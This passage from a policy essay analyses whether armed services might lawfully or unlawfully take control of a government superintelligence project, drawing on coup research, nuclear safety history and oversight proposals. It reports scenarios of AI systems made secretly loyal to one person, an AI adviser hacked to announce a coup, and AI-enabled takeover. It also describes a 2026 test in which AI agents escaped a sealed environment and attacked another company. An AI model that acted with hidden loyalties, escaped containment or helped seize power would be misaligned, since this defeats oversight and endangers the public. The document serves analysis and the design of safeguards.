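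Guarding the project could raise a service's chance of taking it over. If that chance, p, rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first version of the model, the threshold for a bid would fall from a third to 0.2. But guarding the project might also give the service a more secure share of the benefits. If that share, s, rose to 0.5 as well, the threshold would rise to one half. A service that was confident of keeping its role as guard could therefore be less inclined to bid than a service without that role, even though its bid would be more likely to succeed.

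States may well not behave this way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over computers that looked harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. In that case, the demand for military protection would become urgent at about the time the service's chance to act was running out.

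If deterrence worked, however, it could delay superintelligence for years. Officers would then be guarding a project that was less likely to succeed, and the lower q would give them less reason to bid for control of it. They would probably have the most reason to bid if deterrence began to fail, because the project could resume with their own people already at the site.

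## Would officers take the project against orders?

The model of a bid assumed that an unlawful seizure would harm a service so much that it would never be worthwhile. In practice, the harm depends mostly on what other members of the armed forces do. A general who sends troops to a data centre needs those troops to go, and then needs every other general to leave them there.

### What holds officers back

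Political scientists have long asked why armed soldiers usually obey unarmed civilians. Samuel Huntington gave the best-known answer in his 1957 book *The Soldier and the State*. He thought that modern officers are professionals like doctors, with a special skill, the management of violence, and a duty to use it for society. He expected them to stay out of politics if civilians let them run purely military matters, an arrangement he called objective control. Under subjective control, a party or leader keeps officers obedient by making them share its politics, which helps that party or leader but not their successors.

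Huntington's bargain needs a clear border between military matters and politics, which superintelligence would blur because the same system might plan an air campaign and draft a tax law. Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, also objected in 1962 that professionalism can lead officers to intervene, because they may come to see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in power. An officer who thought that way, and who saw the system mainly as a weapon, could regard keeping it from a reckless president as part of the job.

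Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) relies less on officers' values and treats civilians as employers who cannot watch everything their employees do. Officers "work" or "shirk" depending on how far their wishes differ from the civilians', how likely they are to be caught, and what punishment they expect. Shirking mostly means delays, leaks and inflated cost estimates, with a coup as the extreme case. Officers inside a superintelligence project would be harder to monitor than officers moving tanks, because a minister might never learn what a general had asked a model to do. Civilians could also punish officers who seized the project only if the government were still strong enough to do so.

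Naunihal Singh studied coups, particularly in Ghana, for his 2014 book *Seizing Power* and concluded that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid killing each other and ending up on the losing side, so they back whoever they expect to win. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on a podcast about AI risk, describes some of the tactics that follow from this. Plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, without exaggerating so much that nobody believes it. Or they call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest don't know what their colleagues think.

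A small calculation can combine these ideas. Let p be the chance that a seizure succeeds, as one officer sees it. Let g be what the government would do to that officer for joining a failure, and r what successful rebels would do to the officer for staying loyal. Finally, let v be the value the officer puts on obeying the law for its own sake. Joining costs (1 − p)g on average, and staying loyal costs pr − v, so the officer joins when

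p > (g + v) / (g + r).

If g and r are both 1, an officer with no regard for the law (v = 0) joins once he thinks success is more likely than failure. If v is 0.5, p, the chance of success, has to exceed 75 per cent. If v is 1 or more, even certain success isn't enough. The professionalism Huntington describes raises v, and the punishments Feaver describes raise g. With v at 0.5, doubling g to 2 raises the threshold from 75 to 83 per cent. Singh's book is about p, which depends on what each officer thinks all the others will do.

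Capturing a data centre might not raise p much, because few officers could check a claim to control a superintelligence, whereas rebels who hold the presidential palace can prove it by letting people see their tanks outside. But if officers already believed in the system's power and thought the claim was true, it might persuade them faster than any radio broadcast.

### How often officers try

The political scientists Powell and Thyne published the most widely used count of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), and they still update it. They count illegal and open attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting head of government. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In their latest update, they tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions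 to the data would follow.

*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a study by International Monetary Fund economists, used an earlier version to look for patterns. It counted 491 coups in 97 countries between 1950 and September 2023, almost exactly half of them successful. The yearly average fell from 12 in the 1960s to 3 in the 2010s and then rose, with 15 coups between 2020 and 2023, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa. The rise has continued since. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and tried and failed to do so in Benin. Including those three, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful coups and five failed ones in Africa since 2020.

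The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is a broader register. It lists more events (1,161 from 1945 to early 2026), partly because it includes plots by outsiders. About a quarter of these (281) were conspiracies that never became attempts, and other plotters presumably gave up without leaving evidence.

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2026) found that soldiers led most coups from 1950 to 2020, and that senior officers were the largest group among the leaders. Senior officers are also the people most likely to have clearances, staff and a seat on a superintelligence project's board.

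Coups are rare in rich countries and in democracies. Londregan and Poole (2011), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, identified poverty as the common factor in coups, using data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Cebotari and colleagues put the average chance of at least one coup at 28 per cent for the poorest fifth of countries and below 5 per cent for the richest fifth. About 92 per cent of coups took place under autocracies, and 53 per cent of those succeeded.

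These figures allow a rough estimate for democracies. Eight per cent of 491 is about 39 coup attempts in nearly 74 years, or one every two years. If there were 50 democracies in a typical year, each had about a 1 per cent chance of an attempt per year, or 5 per cent over a project lasting five years. The overall success rate of half implies that only about one in eight attempts against democracies succeeded, so the chance of a successful coup during the project would be under 1 per cent. That success rate may be too low, because a democracy where a coup succeeds soon becomes an autocracy, and yearly data may record it as one. But even if half the attempts had succeeded, the chance would be under 3 per cent. It should be lower still for a country as rich as the United States or Britain, since many of the democracies in the data were poor and new.

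There are two reasons to be careful with that number. First, Powell and Thyne define a coup as aimed at the head of government, so their data would not include an admiral who took over a laboratory but left the president in office. The data are therefore better evidence of officers' general willingness to break the law than of their willingness to seize a project. Second, no plotter in the data was trying to get anything like a superintelligence. Rich democracies may have few coups partly because generals there have comfortable careers and little to gain from taking power, but they would have much more to gain from a system that could decide every future war.

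Master's students at the London School of Economics tested which conditions best predict coups, using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. They report in *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* that the military's existing influence in government mattered more than six times as much as the next variable. That influence may not cause coups, but if it does, a government that lawfully gave its officers control of a superintelligence project would raise the chance that they later disobeyed it.

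### What soldiers would need besides the building

Even if troops obeyed orders to seize the main data centre and succeeded, the officers would still need the model weights, enough computing power to run them, the passwords and encryption keys, and people who know how to operate the system.

The weights might be on disks in the building, but a well-run project would encrypt them, and the staff could delete the working copies as soldiers arrived. Even if the soldiers got a usable copy, the government might have another at a second site. It would have lost its monopoly, but it could still use its system against the rebels, starting with a search for weaknesses in their networks.

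Chips are harder to hide and harder to use under siege. A large data centre draws as much electricity as a city, usually through a few power lines that soldiers inside the fence do not control. The government could cut those lines and the site's fibre cables. Backup generators typically have enough fuel for hours or days. The rebels couldn't easily move the chips, because thousands of them have to work together with special cooling and networking equipment. As a last resort, a government that still commanded an air force could destroy the site.

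Soldiers who seize the site can threaten the staff there, but if starting the system takes approval from three people and one of them is in another city, the soldiers also have to find and capture that person before someone cancels the credentials. Engineers can also store keys in hardware that erases them when anyone tampers with it. A seizure would still be possible, but these measures add steps that take time, which plotters rarely have. The 1961 revolt in Algiers, for example, was over in about four days.

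The staff would be the hardest part of the project to control. Soldiers can force an engineer to sit at a keyboard but would struggle to tell whether the engineer was doing the work properly. A small deliberate error in a training run might go unnoticed for weeks. The physicists at Los Alamos stayed out of uniform because the Army couldn't replace them. AI engineers under armed guard would have similar leverage and a much stronger motive to use it.

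The model might not cooperate either. Developers train the versions they release to refuse some requests, which could include requests for help with a coup. They also keep versions with few such restrictions for their own research. Without one of those, the soldiers would need staff to retrain the model, and the staff might refuse.

An officer who already ran the project would face almost none of these obstacles. A general with custody and command would already control access to the site, the night shift and the unrestricted models, and could seize the project by ignoring an order to hand it over. The government would then need troops to take it back. It would have to persuade other officers to attack a site full of their colleagues, and any commander who hesitated would be helping the general. The Army gave up the atomic bombs in January 1947 without such a standoff. But giving a military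 service lawful control of the project would still remove most of the practical barriers to its officers keeping it against orders.

### Coups without accomplices

All these restraints work only if a plotter needs other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, including systems able to control robots that replace soldiers. It identifies three dangers.

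- **Loyalty to one person.** Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who are willing to follow orders. AI systems could be built to obey one leader whatever the order. In one of their examples, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** A system might appear to serve the public while working for somebody else. If it also helped to design its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them, and eventually to the systems that an army buys.
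- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have much better AI than anyone else. Davidson expects a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as the previous three years. On that estimate, a rival only four months behind could be hopelessly outclassed.

In the calculation above, a robot soldier has no v unless somebody trains it to value the law, and it has no reason to fear g or r. Its commander would only have to convince the remaining humans that the coup will succeed, and might not need many robots to do so. Davidson said on the podcast that 10 per cent of an army's systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

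Davidson and colleagues support this with coups that involved very few people: 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. The Gabonese example is weaker than it looks, because French troops put the president back in office within days, which makes the coup a failure under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The other two fit Singh's account, in which a small force wins because nobody fights it.

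Their most relevant scenario for a government project starts in 2030, when the United States puts all its most advanced AI work into one body, "Project Prometheus", led by the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the project approaches superintelligence, he comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers can't find the hidden loyalty because nobody else's AI is good enough, and the armed forces fill with drones, tanks and communications networks that obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and the generals are unable to stop them.

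Fear that a service will try to take control sets off the events in this scenario, though no service does try. This is the commitment problem again, with the project's head striking first. A service that talked openly about taking over a project might therefore cause the outcome it most wanted to prevent, even if it did not intend to break the law. The scenario also removes the usual defence against a civilian usurper. Human soldiers would probably have refused to surround the White House, but the army had already replaced many of them.

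Davidson and colleagues also describe a military coup that needs no robots. In their scenario, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers decide that the civilian government is about to ruin the country's security. They are among the few people cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, so they break into the adviser and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. Singh's plotters had to capture a radio station and hope that people believed the broadcast, whereas these officers speak through a source that every commander already consults. This seems the most plausible of the scenarios involving an armed service, because it requires only that its members habitually ask the same system for advice.

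### Replies and a probability

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a good objection to secret loyalties. If a company can train a model to hide whom it serves, it should worry that the model is also hiding goals of its own. Someone with a comfortable life might not risk everything on a system that could be lying to them. Davidson was not convinced, because the developers could have private tests that the model had never learned to cheat, and they would expect to be able to teach a model to deceive some time before one could do it on its own. But he agreed that a plotter would need to spread the system through the armed forces faster than would otherwise be wise, and that fear of a hidden goal might discourage this.

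The objection applies more strongly to officers than to a company's chief executive. A service that seized a project would get a system that other people had trained. Its officers could not easily find out whether the system was secretly loyal to Reeves or a foreign government, and the engineers best able to check would be their prisoners.

There are also practical difficulties, some of which Davidson raised himself. Armies use hundreds of different systems from many suppliers. A hidden loyalty would have to go undetected in enough of them to matter, even though security staff are already looking for Chinese sabotage. Davidson said this might turn out to be impossible. The scenarios with robots also depend on armed forces having replaced large numbers of soldiers. None has done so, and a general who wanted to surround the White House would still need human soldiers to agree.

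Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He assumed that a coup would need a couple of unlikely steps, each with a chance of about 40 per cent. Multiplying them gives 16 per cent, which he rounded to about 10. He then wondered whether he should go higher, because a company and a president each offered a separate route. Two independent routes at 10 per cent each would give a combined chance of 19 per cent.

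Davidson's 10 per cent estimate was mainly about company leaders and presidents, not about an armed service seizing a superintelligence project. He considers established democracies fairly resistant to military coups, so officers acting for themselves would account for a small part of the 10 per cent. The figure is still well above the rate at which coups have succeeded in democracies, so anyone who accepts it has to believe that AI will change the odds a great deal. Most of the reasons for believing this apply to whoever already controls the system.

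### Dismissals in the United States

American officers have a strong record of obeying civilians, but the relationship has been strained since 2025. That February, President Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, and the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force. In April, Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command and so held the post most likely to matter to a superintelligence project. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that some members of Congress see the firings of senior officers as politically motivated, and interprets both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill partly as attempts to rein in the Pentagon.

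Presidents may dismiss generals. Truman's removal of MacArthur is the standard example of civilian control working. In Feaver's terms, a president who never punished officers would soon have trouble getting them to obey. The officers dismissed in 2025 left when told to, which suggests that officers were still in the habit of obeying.

The reasons for dismissals matter more than the number. Dismissing officers for disobeying lawful orders teaches the rest to obey lawful orders, but dismissing them because the president doubts their personal loyalty teaches the rest to be loyal to the president, which turns Huntington's objective control into subjective control. Removing the lawyers may have the most lasting effect, because officers normally ask a lawyer about a doubtful order. Hegseth said he wanted legal advisers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks, which is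 reasonable, but the lawyers now have a reason to be careful about saying no.

All this probably makes a service less likely to defy the White House. It could occasionally make defiance more likely, since an officer who expects to lose everything anyway has less reason to stay loyal. In the earlier calculation, a loyal officer with v at 0.5 needed a 75 per cent chance of success to join a seizure. If staying loyal also meant an expected loss of 0.25 from a coming purge, the officer would need only a 62.5 per cent chance. But American generals who fall out of favour can expect a pension and a job in industry, so this effect should be small.

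The greater risk is that officers take control of the project for a president who has no legal authority to give them control of it. Suppose Congress has put the project in the Energy Department by statute, but the president orders the Air Force to occupy the site and repeats the order after a court forbids it. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse plainly illegal orders, but they must presume that other orders are lawful. The Soviet officers who arrested Beria had a premier's word and no easy way to check the rules. An American colonel at the site could read the court's ruling, but might reasonably wonder whether a higher court would soon overturn it.

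Forecasting models based on past coups are bad at detecting this kind of crisis. The LSE students' model missed the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It used structural conditions such as the military's political influence, but the attack came from a president's supporters after he lost an election. Davidson thinks American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution is one of the main obstacles to a president who wants to overthrow the system. He notes that Trump has had friction with the military when seeking its help against protests. If he is right about that obstacle, choosing officers for their personal loyalty to the president would weaken it long before robots did.

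### China

China's People's Liberation Army has always been the armed wing of the Communist Party, whereas America's military belongs to the state. The Party founded the army before there was a People's Republic, and Mao's rule that the Party commands the gun is still official doctrine. The system is designed for subjective control, with political commissars sharing authority with commanders at each level and party committees making the important decisions inside military units. Xi Jinping, who leads the Party, also chairs the Central Military Commission, the military's top body.

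A single service would find it very hard to make its own bid for control of a superintelligence project under this system. The heads of the navy, air force and missile force lost their seats on the commission in 2017. The services also cannot appeal to friendly committees in an independent legislature, as American services can. In 2024 Xi broke up the force responsible for space and computer networks and put its successors directly under the commission. The units with the most relevant skills therefore answer to the centre, much as the organisation guarding China's nuclear warheads did until 1979.

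Xi has also removed much of the high command. Six officers joined the commission with him in 2022. By the end of January 2026 the authorities had expelled or begun investigating five of them, including both original vice chairmen, Zhang Youxia and He Weidong. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, had led the armed forces' corruption investigations. Most of the official charges concerned corruption and disloyalty, and outsiders can't tell how far to believe them. The purges could mean that Xi's control is nearly complete, or that he found networks of officers he had reason to fear. Either way, a general considering an unauthorised move would have to trust colleagues who might be informers, and would find it very hard to create the shared expectation of success that Singh considers essential.

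Fear can drive officers to act as well as hold them back. A Chinese general who falls from favour may face life in prison, so staying loyal is much riskier than it is for an American general. That could matter in a succession crisis, when nobody would know whom the Central Military Commission would obey.

Lawful military control would be easy by comparison. Xi could assign a project to the Central Military Commission without a new statute or a budget vote, and there is no realistic chance that a court would stop him. China's atomic bomb programme worked roughly like this. Companies would have little power to object, and a public quarrel like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic is hard to imagine in China. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and the government has for many years promoted "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between industry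 and the armed forces. Researchers at military institutes have built tools on openly available AI models, including one from the American company Meta, and military buyers have asked for products that use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Davidson thinks that China and Russia are at very high risk of what he calls an executive coup, in which a leader removes the last checks on their own power, because their leaders have already done half the work of removing such checks. He admitted that he sometimes feels hopeless about preventing it. If the army took over a Chinese superintelligence project, it would most likely be following the leader's orders and increasing his power, and the armed services would gain only as much as he allowed. Foreign governments might first learn about such a transfer from a procurement notice, or when a laboratory's researchers suddenly stopped appearing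 at public conferences.

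## Would military control be more dangerous than civilian control?

Keeping the armed forces away from a superintelligence project makes sense only if somebody else would run it more safely. Officers could reasonably doubt this, since the likely alternatives are the head of a company, a president with a few advisers, or an intelligence agency.

### What officers could offer

An officer arguing for military control would probably begin with security. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that AI companies instead depend on distributing their models quickly and widely to make money. The article also describes a test in July 2026 in which tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but found a way onto the internet and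 attacked another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help with their task. Nuclear weapons can't act on their own as these agents did, so experience of guarding them may help less with AI than it seems.

Officers are also under stricter discipline than engineers. An engineer who ignores a safety rule may lose a job, whereas an officer who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison. Officers are bound by their oath too, and they would not own shares that rose in value if the project released a system early.

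A chain of command should also make it clear who answers for each decision. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the US Navy's nuclear-powered fleet, thought that unless you could point to the person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had really been responsible. *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) still quotes this as part of the programme's philosophy. Identifying that person would be hard in a joint venture of several companies and three government departments.

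Military discipline has not always kept nuclear secrets and weapons secure, however. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, recalls that Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander at a Titan II missile site, gave the Soviet Union launch codes and attack options that the whole nuclear force used. In 2007 an Air Force bomber crew took off without knowing that their plane carried six nuclear missiles. The Air Force could change its codes after Cooke's betrayal, but a superintelligence project could not make stolen model weights useless to the thief.

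### The Navy's reactors

The Navy's safety record with nuclear reactors is the best evidence for military control. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026) reports that by July 2026, American ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident that harmed human health or the environment. Williams is a former submarine officer who heads the Energy Department agency that supports the programme, so he is not neutral. But the ships visit ports in more than 50 countries and dependencies, where a large radioactive release would be hard to hide.

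By the end of 2024, the programme's reactors had operated for a combined total of about 7,600 years. If each reactor had a 1 in 2,500 chance of a harmful accident per year, the chance of having none in that time would be (1 − 1/2,500)^7,600, or about 5 per cent. The true risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 2,500, but the record alone cannot show that it is much lower. With 97 reactors, a risk of 1 in 2,500 would still mean an accident about every 26 years.

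The record also covers only reactor accidents, so it leaves out the loss of the submarine USS Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. An AI project could similarly report that its model had never malfunctioned, even if people had died because it shut down when they needed it.

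Rickover's methods probably explain much of the Navy's success. A small headquarters of specialists makes all the major technical decisions and keeps its own representatives at laboratories and shipyards. Operators learn why the plant behaves as it does, and must requalify when they join a new ship. After trying a liquid-metal design on one submarine, Rickover's engineers settled on a fairly simple water-cooled reactor that stays stable without immediate action by its operators. A superintelligence project could copy the management and training practices, but nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that is stable in the same way.

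Military control alone does not explain the record. The US Army had its own reactor programme, and in January 1961 one of its small reactors in Idaho exploded and killed three servicemen after one of them pulled a control rod out too far. That July, a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks. Rickover was "widely despised within the Navy", as Williams puts it, but had strong support in Congress. He also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so the Navy could not easily overrule him. A service with sole control of a superintelligence project might not tolerate an officer like that.

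### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

The Air Force's record with nuclear weapons is much less reassuring. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to uncover a series of near-accidents, many of them in the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. Sagan gives more examples in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz.

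During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California. It then launched the tenth on a previously scheduled test flight, although Soviet observers might have mistaken this for an attack. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without anyone else's agreement, and somebody later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. On 28 October, a radar operator loaded a test tape by mistake, and the air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida.

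Sagan builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are "normal" because of how a system is built. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, with no slack between its parts, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, adds that the interests of people inside an organisation limit what the organisation learns from accidents. For example, a commander can avoid both personal blame and having to change a procedure by blaming a junior operator, so operators have good reason not to report mistakes.

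Extra safeguards can make a complex system more dangerous. Strategic Air Command kept an armed bomber circling over a radar station in Greenland so that its crew could check whether an attack had destroyed the station. Nobody at headquarters had considered that the bomber might crash and its bombs explode, which would have looked like an attack on the station. An AI project might similarly use one model to monitor another and find that both had the same fault.

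Supporters of the opposing view, "high reliability theory", argue that good design, training and discipline can make very dangerous work safe. Borrie (2014) compares the two theories in *A Limit to Safety* and sides with Sagan. Supporters of high reliability theory can point out that no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident with its full force. But one document that Blair cites lists incidents from 1950 to 1968 that involved at least 1,200 weapons and included 32 serious accidents. Because so much depended on luck, the record doesn't show that the military could handle a superintelligence.

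Secrecy made the problems harder to correct. Blair, who served at SAC in the early 1970s, argues that even presidents and defence secretaries often did not know how great the dangers were. The president had a "black book" of nuclear attack options, but senior civilians responsible for nuclear planning could not examine it until a defence secretary insisted in the 1980s. If a service controlled a superintelligence project, civilians might likewise need that service's permission to see evidence of its mistakes.

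### When safety delays use

The services have sometimes resisted safety devices, especially those that might delay a weapon's use. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need to change how the United States looked after its nuclear stockpile, according to Common Dreams' *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014). State Department lawyers disagreed and supported a locking device, as The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* records. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with coded locks, according to the National Security Archive. But missile crews in the United States could launch without an unlock code until 1977.

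Officers reasonably worried that a lock could jam during an attack and disarm the country. Some civilians may have shared this worry. In a declassified conversation with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a speaker who was apparently a member of Congress objected to putting locks on weapons aboard American ships for fear of "an operational obstruction or delay", according to a transcript held by the National Security Archive. Money was a less respectable reason for resistance. In the 1970s, Borrie writes, the Air Force opposed extra safety measures in its warheads because it wanted to spend its budget on new weapons.

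This helps explain why the Navy's reactors and the Air Force's bombs have such different safety records. A safer reactor protects the crew and keeps the ship moving, so safety and readiness mostly go together, whereas a lock on a bomb protects everyone else and may slow down the people who have to use it. A service would probably work hard to stop a superintelligence from turning on its operators, but be less keen on a rule that made the system wait for a civilian's approval.

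### Goals set by war

Sagan also argues that officers are unusually likely to favour preventive war, attacking a rival now because it will be more dangerous later, because their training prepares them to expect conflict, seek decisive victories and leave the political consequences to others. In 1950 Truman dismissed the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for publicly advocating a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Three years later, General Nathan Twining warned the other Joint Chiefs that the United States might have to consider general war before Soviet nuclear forces grew too strong. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs thought an attack on China's nuclear sites was feasible, while senior State Department officials argued against one.

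Waltz replied that officers are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan accepted that this might be true in general but thought preventive war was an exception. Some civilians also supported preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews. President Eisenhower, a former general, rejected it, and in 1954 asked a group of officers what they would do after winning such a war. An officer's job may therefore matter more than a military background. A service that controlled a superintelligence project would have the job of preparing for war with the country most likely to catch up, and could see a shrinking lead as a reason to attack.

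War would also give an armed service a reason to use a new system before anyone had tested it properly. But civilian organisations hurry too. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger although engineers had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, and seven people died. NASA could have waited for warmer weather, but a commander who expects an attack tomorrow may believe that waiting is riskier.

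Foreign governments would probably be more alarmed by a project under military command, because they would assume it was building a weapon. Civilian control would reassure them only slightly if the civilians worked for the Energy Department, which makes American nuclear warheads.

### The other possible holders

| Holder | Who could remove the person in charge | Armed force available | Main reason to hurry |
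|---|---|---|---|
| Armed service | The head of government | Its own troops | Fear of losing a war |
| Company head | The board or shareholders | None | Investors and rival companies |
| President acting alone | Congress or the voters | All the services, if they obey | Elections and foreign rivals |
| Intelligence agency | The head of government | Usually very little | Fear of missing a threat |

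War on the Rocks notes that a company head has no troops but no democratic mandate either. A company's internal checks can also be weak. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Still, a government can regulate or prosecute a company, and customers can go elsewhere if the company has competitors.

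An intelligence agency would be good at keeping a project secret, which would also make it hard to supervise. From 1945 to 1975, American companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, and few people in Congress knew. An agency without many armed people would find it harder than an army to take over a state, but a superintelligence might help it find compromising information on everyone who could object.

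Presidents are elected, and War on the Rocks lists three safeguards: impeachment, the separate constitutional procedure for removing an unfit president, and officers' refusal of unlawful orders. The last is a good argument for military custody, because a president who wanted to use the system to rig an election would need the officers' cooperation, whereas a small civilian team chosen for its loyalty might obey. But if the armed service holding the system misused it, the president might have nobody able to stop it.

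Putting the project in a civilian department would not fully separate it from armed force, because the president commands both. The separation would depend on Congress, the courts and officials willing to refuse an order. Military control still seems more dangerous than control by a supervised civilian agency, because a military service has its own troops and tends to put readiness first. But it might be safer than control by a president whom nobody could restrain. Secrecy, hidden faults and exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous whoever had sole control of the project, military or civilian.

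### One project or several

Having several projects might therefore be safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares how one project and several would affect competition, security and the concentration of power.

The race between Western companies may tempt them to neglect safety, and a single project would end it. A single project could also combine their computing power and build a larger lead over China, which would give the project time to slow down later. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might respond by combining its own projects. Companies can also compete to be safer, and regulation could restrain a race between them. A single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, which would make it harder to beat China but allow more time to make AI safe.

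It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several. Suppose three projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, so a single project would be safer if its risk stayed below that. It could probably afford better protection, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke foreign governments to attack earlier.

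Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. With several projects, outside experts can test a rival's system and expose hidden loyalties, and companies have to sell good models to keep their customers. Rules could require a single project to share its models, but it might ignore them once it became powerful enough. Davidson and colleagues also consider the risk of an AI-enabled coup significantly higher when only one project is at the frontier. Having several projects would make a military takeover harder too, because a service that seized one would still face the others.

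Hadshar and Davidson conclude, very tentatively, that centralising is probably harmful overall. They put the risk that an AI with the wrong goals takes over at below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that many estimates are higher. Someone with a higher estimate could reasonably prefer one slow, closely supervised project, since each additional project is another chance to build a system that nobody can control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project shared by several governments. No single army would command it, although the army of the country housing the data centre would still have the easiest physical access to it.

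## What oversight could keep the project out of a service's hands?

A government running a single project would need different safeguards against lawful and unlawful takeovers by a military service. A service that seeks control lawfully still obeys orders, so the safeguards have to limit what presidents, legislators and project directors can hand over to it. Once officers disobey orders to seize the project, they can be stopped only by controls on keys and machines and by other people's refusal to cooperate. Few measures protect against both kinds of takeover, and each can be removed by someone.

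| Safeguard | Effect on a lawful bid | Effect on an unlawful seizure | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian ownership in statute | Stops a transfer by presidential order | Makes an order to seize the site plainly illegal | Congress, or a president whom the courts fail to stop |
| Ban on spending money to move the project | Blocks a transfer, usually for a year | Almost none | Congress, by letting it lapse |
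| Liaison seat for the services | Gives them less reason to bid | Little, and officers may learn to run the system | Congress |
| Dedicated committee of Congress | Can expose a gradual takeover and refuse money | Little | Leaders of the House and Senate |
| Board with binding powers | Can refuse a service access | Little | Congress, or a president who can dismiss its members |
| Separate audit and protected dissent | Exposes a gradual takeover | May expose a plot | A president who can dismiss the auditor |
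| Keys split between agencies | Makes a secret handover harder | Stops troops from using what they capture | Enough key holders acting together |
| AI trained to obey the law | Almost none | The system refuses to help | Whoever can retrain it |
| Several suppliers | Leaves the winner with only part of the technology | Leaves the government with another system | Whoever merges the projects |

### Ownership, money and seats

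The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under civilian ownership, but the services still ended up with every finished weapon because the act let the president order deliveries to them. A statute for superintelligence could leave out that clause, so that any transfer would need a new vote in Congress. It should also count copying the weights as a transfer. Otherwise the Energy Department could give the Air Force a copy without a vote, as long as it kept the original.

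Legislators would probably want an exception for war, and a service would then argue that the exception applied. A narrower exception might let officers use the system in wartime on civilian-run computers, without receiving a copy.

Congress can also forbid officials to spend money on a transfer. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a similar ban in the current defence act, which forbids spending money to change the powers of the head of Cyber Command. That ban protects a military command, but Congress could use the same kind of ban to keep model weights from being moved to one. Such bans often last only a year, so a committee friendly to the services could quietly let one lapse.

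The same act requires the director of the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. In the earlier example of a project that asked for protection, officers gained much of their influence by writing security rules. A founding statute could let military agencies advise on security but leave the decisions to the project's civilian director.

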